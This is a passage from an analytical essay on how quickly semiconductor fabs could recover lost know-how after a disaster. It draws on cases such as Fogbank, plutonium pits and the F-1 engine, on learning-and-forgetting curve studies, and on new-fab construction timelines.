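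The industry has also rarely faced two serious problems at once. The Kumamoto earthquake came during the helium shortage, but TSMC's fab there had enough materials and little damage, so neither problem made the other much worse. After a regional loss, many fabs would need the same engineers and machines at the same time. Surviving suppliers might also have less to sell, and the Russian and Chinese restrictions on helium suggest that governments would keep some of that supply for their own industries.

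A global catastrophe would leave chip makers with much less outside help than they had in these cases. The owner of a fab damaged as badly as Naka was in the 2011 earthquake could not count on a thousand workers arriving each day, or on toolmakers having parts to send. None of these cases shows whether such a fab would restart in one year, in ten, or at all.

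## Histories of manufacturing skills that were lost

No leading-edge fab has had to restart without the people who ran it. The closest precedents involve a warhead material, plutonium parts, submarines and a rocket engine. In each case, production stopped or slowed for years before engineers tried to revive at least part of it.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in several American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, last made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

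Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later investigated what went wrong. According to its report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. NNSA had dismantled the factory, except for a pilot plant that could make only small test quantities.

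NNSA planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute. It gave up on the substitute almost at once, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident it could repeat what it had done before. Yet NNSA had warned in a review of an earlier warhead programme that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money went to other warheads, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned.

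The new factory opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing building at Y-12 in 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning the process, but the delay left only one. In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches. A crash programme called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late.

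*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2009) explained the cause. The old factory's purification had left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody had known this, so nobody had recorded it, tested for it or controlled it. The new factory's purification removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

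The original staff did not know the crucial fact either, so better records would not have prevented NNSA's problem. They had seen similar failures without finding the cause. A rebuilt fab could easily have the same problem, because it would buy chemicals, gases and spare parts from new suppliers, and any of these might differ from the old ones in a way that no specification covers. TSMC's bad batch of photoresist in 2019 contained a compound that should not have been there. A missing compound could do as much harm and might be harder to detect.

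GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay. Some accounts give $92 million, but they count the substitute twice. The $69 million was only about 1% to 3% of the cost of the W76 programme, which NNSA estimated at between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion in different years. The delay was a bigger problem than the cost because the lack of one material held up the whole warhead.

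People disagreed about whether NNSA had lost a skill. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the agency's spokesman denied losing any crucial ones, and also described a series of failed attempts to duplicate Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management had at least as much to do with the trouble as any loss of skill. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded that Fogbank production had only needed some emphasis. Both groups opposed new warheads, whose supporters were citing Fogbank as a reason to replace the old designs.

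The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. The new factory started work around spring 2006, and NNSA had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as NNSA had originally expected. NNSA needed that time because the knowledge had been lost, and bad management left too little room for it in the schedule.

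### Can a technology be uninvented?

University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) had already argued, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that a whole technology could be lost, not just a single material like Fogbank. They claimed that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented.

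The argument starts from the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can store explicit knowledge in documents and files, and it will last if enough copies exist. Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and teach it in person. It may die out if they stop for long enough, with two generations as the suggested figure. Later engineers could not simply copy the old product, because no complete set of instructions ever existed. They would have to reinvent it. MacKenzie, who gives a version of the argument in the 1996 book *Knowing Machines*, adds that this need not be any easier than the original invention.

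The history of the first atomic bomb is part of the evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but had to work out much of it again for themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, who described how much their work depended on judgement.

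Nobody has tested the claim about a long pause, since no country has stopped for two generations and then started again. MacKenzie also concedes that a second attempt would have some advantages. Newcomers would know roughly how hard the task was, could bring in skills from related industries, and might find a simpler route to a cruder product. Chip makers would have all of these advantages. They could recruit engineers who had made memory chips, displays or solar cells, and could begin with older kinds of chip.

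In one respect, though, chipmaking knowledge is easier to lose than bomb-making knowledge. MacKenzie says that explicit knowledge cannot be lost if it is widely spread, "barring social catastrophe". A fab's recipes are explicit, but they are trade secrets, so few copies exist. TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan presumably hold the recipes for the processes they run, but the recipes for its newest processes might exist only in Taiwan. A disaster there could destroy written knowledge as well as tacit knowledge.

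#### Collins and the laser builders

The best evidence that written instructions can fall short comes from a small study of physicists. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had first operated two years earlier. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited five laboratories in North America.

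Several of the people he spoke to had tried using written sources alone, and none had succeeded that way. The successful laboratories learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by taking on someone who had worked there. Even a visit did not guarantee success, because the hosts did not always know which details mattered.

A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins said that people who tried to build a laser with only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. The long wire had too much inductance (resistance to a rapid change in current) for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

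Missing knowledge could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory received equations for the shape of its electrodes and got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked well. Collins thought collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

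Some of the knowledge was missing because scientists deliberately left details out of their articles, not because it was tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Survivors with a chipmaker's internal files would therefore have much more to go on than readers of its published papers. Still, some of the builders who failed had internal reports too. One American laboratory set out to follow an unusually complete article, which even listed part numbers, but it first telephoned the article's authors and changed the electrode material as a result.

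A British defence laboratory and a French one reinvented the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians built it. Other skills have been much harder to learn from a distance. Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat a Moscow group's measurements on sapphire crystals, and succeeded only after people from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other.

### Knowledge spread over many specialties

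Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to the uninvention argument in 2007. In his summary of Collins's study, groups that built a working laser had almost always visited a group that already had one. A few people can understand a whole laser, but nobody understands a whole nuclear weapon, because designers, metalworkers, chemists and many other specialists each know their own part. Sims argued that coordinating their work is itself a skill, and that knowledge changes form as people, tools and organisations change. A pause would therefore weaken some specialties, transform others and leave some almost untouched.

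The Fogbank case fits this view rather well. The trouble arose because one production step depended on a side effect of another, so experts on each step could have done their own job correctly and still made a bad product. NNSA also ended up with different knowledge from what it had lost. The old staff had a process that usually worked, while the new staff had a written requirement for the impurity and a way to measure it.

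A fab has specialists in lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement, who are often in contact with the toolmakers' engineers. Process integration engineers make these steps work together. For instance, they might decide whether a small change in etching is worth the trouble it causes in the next deposition step. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, most of the separate specialties would survive at Intel, Samsung, ASML and other companies, but the skill of integrating TSMC's particular processes could disappear.

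MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies that another company could not copy those processes from files alone. Sims's argument implies that it might not need to, because surviving specialists could improve a process of their own until it made equally good chips. Both could be true, and which matters more depends on what customers need. For example, Nvidia could redesign its chips for Intel's or Samsung's process, which would take some years, and would then have little need for TSMC's.

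Spreading knowledge over many specialties protects it less in a global catastrophe. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* examines how the large system of people and plants in the American weapons complex could break down after the Cold War. Chip making has the same weakness because it depends on many skills at once, some of which only one company has. If it needed 20 such skills, and each independently had a 90% chance of surviving a disaster, the chance that all 20 would survive would be about 12%. Engineers could work on recovering several lost skills at the same time, but they couldn't produce a finished chip until they had recovered the slowest one.

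### Plutonium pits, submarines and a rocket engine

The table compares Fogbank with three other attempts to revive production, which give a better idea of how much of the delay comes from lost skill.

| Product | Last made before the gap | Decision to restart | First success | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fogbank | 1980s | 2000 | 2008 | Lost records and staff, no factory, an unknown impurity |
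| US plutonium pits | 1989 | 1996 | 2007, in small numbers | No factory for large numbers |
| British nuclear submarines | 1998 (last launch) | 1997 (order for the next class) | 2007 (next launch) | Too few experienced designers and managers |
| F-1 rocket engine | About 1970 | None | Test of one component in 2013 | No customer, factory or suppliers |

#### Plutonium pits

The Rocky Flats Plant near Denver made almost all American pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads, from 1952 to 1989, when it stopped after federal investigators raided it over breaches of environmental law. The government later demolished the plant. Staff boxed up its production records and sent them to a vault, where they were nearly forgotten, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

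In 1996 the government assigned production of new pits to Los Alamos, which already made a few for nuclear tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) announced the laboratory's first pit fit for the stockpile, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped production. But the laboratory made only about 30 over the next few years, while Rocky Flats had made more than a thousand a year at its peak. Congress later required Los Alamos to reach 30 a year by 2026, and officials then delayed the date to about 2028. In 2023 GAO estimated that restoring production to 80 pits a year would cost $18 billion to $24 billion or more.

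Most of the know-how seems to have survived. Bartman (2021), in *Knowledge transfer*, interviewed five former Rocky Flats employees who had gone to work for Los Alamos. One, David Olivas, had run the shop that made the plutonium parts for every weapon in the current stockpile. He retired in 2006 but returned as a contractor, mainly to pass on what he knew. Another, Frank Gibbs, had been the lead plutonium development engineer on the W88 warhead and retired in 2021. So skilled people were still available 32 years after Rocky Flats stopped production, though probably not for much longer. The billions of dollars are mostly for buildings and equipment that meet modern safety rules.

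Los Alamos could make a few good plutonium pits long before it could make many. A rebuilt chip industry might likewise have a small production line that proved the skill had survived but made too few chips to matter for AI.

#### Astute submarines

Britain never completely stopped building nuclear submarines, but the work dwindled. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had designed the Vanguard class in the 1980s and launched the last of its four boats in 1998. The government ordered the next class, Astute, in 1997. By then the yard had lost thousands of workers, many experienced designers had left, and the Ministry of Defence had cut its technical staff and passed more responsibility to a contractor new to the role.

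By 2009 the Astute submarine programme was 57 months late, and its first three submarines were expected to cost £1.35 billion (53%) more than planned. HMS Astute took ten years from order to launch, compared with about six for HMS Vanguard, which suggests that the problems added roughly four years.

Britain's Astute submarine project lacked some know-how, although the yard and the customer still existed. New design software and a poor contract also contributed to the problems, so the gap in experience cannot explain the whole overrun. From 2003 the American submarine builder Electric Boat helped the project recover. About a hundred of its experienced people worked on Astute, and one of them became its project director. Britain could borrow these skills because an ally had kept building submarines. Intel or Samsung might similarly provide chipmaking skills after the loss of Taiwan, but after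 a global catastrophe there might be nobody to borrow from.

#### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. Rocketdyne stopped making the engines in about 1970, and they last flew in 1973. NASA kept the drawings on microfilm, contrary to a popular story that it lost them, and Rocketdyne recorded its engineers' production knowledge before the team broke up.

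In 2012 NASA engineers, many too young to have seen a Saturn V fly, took apart a stored F-1, the rocket's first-stage engine, to find out how it worked. The drawings did not fully describe it, because skilled workers had welded and adjusted each engine by hand and had recorded some of their methods only in personal notes or not at all. The engineers scanned the parts to make computer models, and in January 2013 they test-fired the gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel pumps.

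They did not try to copy the engine exactly, because they had a better option. NASA gave the company Dynetics about $73 million to study boosters that would use an updated engine, the F-1B, with far fewer parts and much less hand welding. NASA never ordered the F-1B, so nobody knows how long full production would have taken. Some of the welders' skills were probably lost, but the original engine has gone unused since 1973 mainly because it had no customers. Engineers who wanted similar thrust could design a new engine with modern tools, and a recovering chip industry might likewise find it easier to develop a new process than to reproduce an old one.

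#### How much of the delay was lost skill?

Restarting production of Fogbank, plutonium pits and Astute submarines took eight to eleven years from the decision to the first success, in each case with a rich country paying and the rest of its economy intact. Only part of that time was spent relearning. Relearning took about two years for Fogbank and, for Astute, at most the roughly four years of extra building time. For pits, the dates don't show how much time went to relearning and how much to preparing a plant.

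These numbers are encouraging for a fab that has lost its staff but still has working suppliers. They may be too low, because a fab has hundreds of interacting steps, and any of them could have a hidden problem like Fogbank's. But a fab makes thousands of wafers a month and measures them constantly, so its engineers could learn from far more trials than NNSA had.

### Tasmania and the number of learners

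Fogbank also shows how quickly a skill can disappear if only a few people have it. By 2000, about a decade after production ended, almost all of the experts had gone. Pit making had employed many more people, and some of them were still teaching after three decades.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the number of people sharing a skill affects whether it survives. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had much simpler tools than mainland Aboriginal people. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that both practices later became rare or vanished.

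In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, so a lucky or talented learner sometimes does better than the teacher. The change in the best skill level from one generation to the next is on average

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N).

A larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the teacher. If α is seven times β, the skill improves in any group of more than about 600 people. If α is nine times β, the group needs about 4,500. A group of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. (These ratios are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for Tasmania.)

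Critics dispute both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment and the risk of going hungry than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people do not reliably copy the most skilled person, and that the archaeological evidence does not show that population size drives technology. Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because other food was a better use of their time, which would mean they gave up a skill they no longer wanted, much as NASA did with the F-1 rocket engine.

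The model fits engineers badly because they can learn from documents, machines and several teachers at once. It still supports the more modest conclusion that a disaster could endanger a skill even if some experts survive, by leaving them too few students. After a global catastrophe, a surviving lithography expert might spend years repairing the electricity grid, with no apprentices and no working machine to teach on.

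### The stories that nobody wrote

These cases are a biased sample, because people rarely write about a factory that restarts an old product without much trouble. The W76 has many parts besides Fogbank, and NNSA presumably made most of the ones it needed without trouble. GAO reported on Fogbank because it was among the most serious technical problems in the two programmes GAO examined. Judging all restarts by such cases would make lost skills look more common, and harder to recover, than they are.

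There is also a bias in the other direction, because people often give up on a skill and find a way to do without it. GAO's other main example was a plastic that NNSA no longer made but needed for the B61 bomb. NNSA tried to develop a replacement, overspent by $11 million and could not get it to work. The military then dropped an old requirement, and NNSA reused the original plastic from retired bombs. The refurbishment finished on schedule, although NNSA still could not make the plastic.

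Nuclear weapons and submarines may also be a poor guide to chips. They have one customer and small production runs, and secrecy limits how many people can learn the work. Chip engineers move between companies and carry skills to new fabs, which should make a complete loss less likely. A fairer sample would include ordinary factories that paused and restarted without attracting attention. Some of them recorded the labour used per unit, and economists have used these records to measure rates of forgetting.

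## Statistical studies of learning, forgetting and destruction

In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright noticed that factories needed about 20% less labour per plane each time the number they had built doubled. Researchers have since found similar patterns in ships, chemicals, machine tools and chips. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, describes a survey of more than 100 studies in which the unit cost after a doubling ranged from 55% to 108% of the cost before it, so in a few factories costs rose with experience. Some economists think a factory that stops producing gradually loses what it has learned.

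### The learning curve with forgetting

The usual formula for the learning curve is

c = a × K^(−b),

where c is the cost of making one unit, K is the factory's experience and a is the cost of the first unit. In the simplest version, K is the number of units made so far. The number b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of K multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% and the factory has a "20% learning rate". A chip that cost $100 after the first thousand would cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand.

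In this version experience never shrinks, so a fab that closed for 20 years would restart as good as ever. To allow for forgetting, economists use

K this month = r × K last month + new output,

where r is the monthly retention rate. During a complete halt there is no new output, so after m months a share r^m of the experience remains, and the unit cost has risen by a factor of r^(−b×m).

With a 20% learning rate and 95% monthly retention, both chosen only for illustration, a two-year halt leaves 29% of the experience and raises the unit cost by 49%. With 99% retention, it leaves 79% and raises the cost by only 8%.

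In a fab, most of the extra cost would come from lower yield. A 49% rise in the cost of a working chip corresponds to a fall in yield from, say, 80% to 54%. The fab would get a third fewer working chips from the same wafers and would take about 50% longer to make enough for a given training run.

The damage would fade once production restarted. Suppose that before the halt the fab had run steadily for long enough that learning from new output balanced forgetting, and that it returned to its old output as soon as it restarted. With 95% retention, its costs would be 17% above the old level after one year and 8% above after two.

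The retention rate matters so much because it compounds every month and because estimates of it differ widely. Estimated learning rates for memory chips run from about 10% to 27%. At 95% monthly retention, cost would rise by 21% to 75% over two years across that range. Estimates of monthly retention range from 75%, which would raise cost ninefold, to 100%, which would not raise it at all.

### Wartime ships

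The evidence for very fast forgetting comes from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, related each yard's monthly output to its labour, equipment and experience, and concluded that experience lost its value rapidly. They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive, presumably because they could copy the earlier ones, but a yard gained little from the others once it was running.

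Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours, and an analysis that treats all ships alike counts the extra hours as forgetting. Thompson found much slower forgetting than the earlier study and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

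The physicist César Hidalgo, quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives the original estimates of knowledge loss as 15% to 25% a month and Thompson's as 3% to 6%. Hidalgo concludes that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is roughly right at 6% a month, but at 3% the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year.

### The Lockheed L-1011

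Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, and its output varied between 4 and 42 a year with demand. It recorded the labour hours for each plane. By the 112th plane, in the fifth year, the hours had fallen to about a sixth of those for the first. They then began to rise, even though the factory's experience, as usually measured by the total number of planes built, was still growing.

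Benkard (2000) showed in *Learning and Forgetting* that the ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but the full production run badly. A curve that retains 96% of experience each month fits both halves of the run. At that rate, 61% of the experience remains after a year without production.

Lockheed lost experience because its experienced workers had left or were doing different work, and individual workers need not have forgotten anything. The company laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them. Under its union contract, senior workers could also take over the jobs of junior ones, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

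In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane, which it built on the same production line. Benkard estimated from the company's records that only about 70% of the experience with one version carried over to the other, and that the first short plane needed about 25% more labour as a result.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that simpler explanations work at least as well. Two of them had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analysed the costs of its MD-80 airliner. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) explains that the three researchers first looked at strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal. The researchers then added strikes and parts shortages to the cost model, along with grounded aircraft, because airlines sometimes demanded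 spare parts from unfinished planes. These factors explained the rise in MD-80 costs without any forgetting, and left forgetting a much smaller role in the L-1011's costs.

The strikes are weak evidence about a disaster, since managers kept working on the production line and the strikers came back. Parts shortages are a better objection to the evidence for forgetting. When a factory speeds up after a slump, its suppliers may fall behind, and workers lose hours to waiting and rearranging jobs. In the cost records, these lost hours look the same as forgetting. The researchers had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure, so their result for the L-1011 is less certain than the one for the MD-80.

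If shortages caused the extra cost, it will disappear when the suppliers recover, but if lost skill caused it, workers will have to learn the job again.

The table shows what each retention rate would mean for a two-year halt. It assumes a 20% learning rate throughout, so the costs are illustrations, not predictions for ships or aircraft.

| Monthly retention | Source of the rate | Experience left | Rise in unit cost |
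| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | Fastest forgetting in Argote and colleagues, according to Hidalgo | 0.1% | Over 800% |
| 94% | Fastest forgetting in Thompson, according to Hidalgo | 23% | 61% |
| 96% | Benkard | 38% | 37% |
| 97% | Slower rate in Thompson, according to Hidalgo | 48% | 27% |
| 99% | Illustration | 79% | 8% |
| 100% | No forgetting, which Thompson thought possible | 100% | 0% |

Using the same learning rate in every row understates the effect in Benkard's case. Fitting the same records with faster forgetting usually requires a higher learning rate, and Benkard's best estimate was about 36%. At that rate and 96% retention, a two-year halt would raise costs by about 85%.

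Thompson's work makes the 75% figure hard to believe. Monthly retention of 96% to 100% looks more likely for a factory that slows down but keeps running, and I would favor the upper part of that range if most of the staff stay.

### Learning in chip factories

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied DRAM, the standard memory chip, using quarterly shipment data for 32 companies and seven chip generations between 1974 and 1992. The companies' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from market prices and each company's market share. On average, costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience.

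A company learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Suppose one company has made 90 of every 100 chips of some kind and a rival has made the other 10. If a competitor's chip counts for 0.3 of one's own, the leader's experience is 90 + (0.3 × 10) = 93, and the rival's is 10 + (0.3 × 90) = 37. With a 20% learning rate, the rival's costs would be about 35% higher than the leader's. If a disaster destroyed the leader, the rival could continue from that level rather than start from nothing.

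The gap between TSMC and its competitors could be larger than this, because the memory companies all made nearly identical products. Irwin and Klenow also could not tell how knowledge spread between companies. Engineers may have changed jobs, compared notes or worked together in joint ventures. If those engineers died, rivals could learn nothing more from them in these ways.

Experience with one generation of memory chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of the seven cases. Seven newcomers entered the market for 64K chips as five older producers left. Much of the knowledge a fab lost during a long halt might therefore have soon become outdated anyway. However, the newcomers could hire experienced engineers and buy working machines, and the shipment records leave out any company that tried to make a chip and failed.

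Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improved because engineers deliberately worked on them, not automatically as fabs produced more chips. According to Lapré's summary of the results, yield in new processes depended on how much engineering work the company had done, not on how many wafers it had made, while in mature processes it depended on both. New processes also took engineers away from older ones, which then improved more slowly. A country that rebuilt several fabs with too few engineers might therefore learn little even if it processed many wafers.

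Hatch and Mowery also found that a company loses some knowledge when it moves a process from the development plant to a factory, because some of what its engineers have learned applies only to the development plant. Moves went better when the two plants were close together and had the same equipment. After a regional loss, the development plant might be gone, and toolmakers might no longer sell the same machines.

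Low yields early in production can make working chips much more expensive. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, compared eight manufacturing processes for the same size of memory chip. They assumed that every wafer cost $1,000 to process, or about $15 a chip before any losses. Early in production, low yield made one company's working chips cost almost $14 more each than the best producer's. For another process, the extra cost was initially $1,466, which implies that only about 1% of its chips worked. The differences between companies narrowed but had not disappeared after three years.

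All of these companies had staff, suppliers and toolmakers, yet Appleyard and colleagues described many chipmaking steps as depending on "art and know-how rather than science". None of the three chip studies estimated a monthly retention rate, so any figure for how fast a fab loses know-how is a guess.

### Losing people and losing buildings

A disaster could kill a fab's engineers, destroy its buildings, or do both, and the learning curve does not measure these losses separately. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared them in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), using German and Austrian university departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many people but few buildings, and others the reverse.

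When a department lost 10% of its scientists, the loss reduced its research output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ). Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, partly because departments that lost good scientists went on to hire weaker ones.

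Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found in 2014 that American patenting rose by about 31% in the research fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany. Engineers who escaped from Taiwan might likewise bring useful knowledge to fabs elsewhere, even if Taiwan's own industry never recovered.

Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson found more hopeful evidence about replacing workers in a 2013 study of an American car plant. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first two months of production. When a second shift started work, it was soon doing about as well as the first. Much of what the first shift had learned was built into the plant's equipment and procedures. A fab might be able to replace machine operators in the same way. Its process engineers, who have to find the causes of unfamiliar faults, are probably harder to replace, like the scientists Waldinger studied.

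Studies of bombed cities also suggest that the effects of physical destruction need not be permanent. American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Donald Davis and David Weinstein, 2002) compared the populations of 303 Japanese cities before and after the war. The typical bombed city regained its former size relative to the others within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima had returned to its earlier growth trend by about 1975. In a 2008 study, Davis and Weinstein found that particular manufacturing industries also tended to return to their former cities.

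City populations are only a rough guide to manufacturing skill, and most residents of the bombed cities survived. The comparison measures each city against the rest of Japan, so it cannot show how long the whole country took to recover. Fifteen years would also be a very long interruption for AI.

Recovery also depended on the surrounding economy. Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm found in 2004 that bombed cities in West Germany tended to return towards their earlier relative sizes, while those in East Germany did not.

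These studies suggest that losing TSMC's engineers would do more lasting damage than losing its fabs, as long as the toolmakers survived. The toolmakers matter because a fab is much harder to replace than a university building. Mathematicians can work in almost any office, but an EUV machine needs mirrors that only Zeiss can make.

### From shipyards to leading-edge fabs

A fab may lose know-how more slowly than shipyards and aircraft plants do. Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry and noted that it had been found only where work was labour-intensive, individual workers' learning was important, and staff turnover was fairly high. In chipmaking, much of the learning consists of small changes to the process, which the fab can keep as machine settings even if an operator leaves.

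Written recipes would help most if the fab itself survived, because its engineers could reload the old settings and compare new measurements with old ones. Hatch and Mowery's work on transfers suggests that the same settings might give different results in a new building. TSMC's yields in Arizona offer a more recent test of this. People also cannot write down what they have not noticed, such as the impurity that Fogbank needed.

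The Lockheed and shipyard cases provide little evidence about complete halts in production. Lockheed still built four planes in its slowest year, which kept some of its people in practice. In a complete halt, a company might lose its staff much faster. If it instead paid them to stay and maintain the machines, it could lose know-how more slowly than Lockheed did.

A disaster could also destroy much of a fab's experience at once. Suppose a fab lost half of its engineers, and with them half of its experience, on the first day, then kept 99% of the remaining experience each month. After two years, it would have 39% of its original experience, and its costs would be about 35% higher, compared with 8% higher if everyone had survived.

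The formula's more basic limitation is that it always predicts some working output at some price. AI companies could probably tolerate chips that cost 50% more to make. A single undiscovered fault that ruined every wafer at a restarted fab would be a much bigger problem, and no one could estimate from a retention rate how long the engineers would need to find it.

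## Attempts to build leading-edge chip plants in new places

A company that opens a fab in a new country has to get a process working in a new building, with many people who have never run it. Rebuilders would have much the same job after a regional loss, so these projects are the nearest thing to a test of recovery. TSMC sent its own engineers to Arizona and Japan. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, licensed its process from IBM. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the best machines and have relied partly on engineers hired from foreign companies.

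### How long a new fab takes

Companies built about 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that the average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or just under two years. Japan was the fastest, at 584 days, and Taiwan averaged 654. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

The full wait is longer than VerWey's count, which leaves out planning and permits and ends at the start of production, when yield may still be low. Most of the 635 fabs were also simpler than a leading-edge fab is today.

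| Step | Rough duration | What could shorten it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site, design and permits | Months to over a year | Emergency powers, a copied design, a site with power and water |
| Shell (the building) | A year or more | Working around the clock |
| Ordering and delivery of machines | About two years for EUV in 2021 | A better place in the queue |
| Installation and qualification (proving that each machine works as it should) | About a year | Experienced crews |
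| First wafers to volume production | Three months or more | Very little |
| Raising yield | Months to years | Experienced engineers, more test wafers |

The steps overlap, and the builder has to order machines early. If the shell takes a year and an EUV machine takes two, a machine ordered on the first day of construction will arrive a year after the building is ready.

Money and political will can speed up construction. The engineering company Exyte says a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte blames slow American permits and the lack of night shifts. In an emergency, a government could address both and might close most of the gap.

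Money does less to increase the supply of machines. One buyer can pay another for its place in ASML's queue, but that doesn't increase the number of EUV machines made that year. By VerWey's figures, the building shell accounts for only 20% to 40% of the cost of a new fab, and much of the rest goes on equipment.

Raising yield is the hardest part to speed up. If a wafer spends three months in the fab, engineers who judge each change by finished chips can complete only four rounds of trial and correction a year. They can also try many changes at once, rush a few wafers through, or test a short run of steps separately. A bigger budget pays for more of these experiments, but experience reduces the number engineers need.

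### TSMC's plants abroad

#### WaferTech

In 1996, long before it built in Arizona, TSMC set up WaferTech, a fab in Camas, Washington, as a joint venture with three of its customers. The fab made its first chips in 1998, but Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, remembered the venture as "a series of ugly surprises". Nearly everything cost more than planned, and the local managers had trouble coordinating with headquarters, so TSMC sent a senior executive to fix the problems. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that operations took four years to become normal, and that profit margins stayed 20% to 25% below those on identical products made in Taiwan.

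WaferTech had its owner's full support and an intact supply chain, and was not even trying to make the most advanced chips. Still, its main problem was high production costs, which would ruin a business in normal times but would matter much less to customers with no other supplier.

#### Arizona

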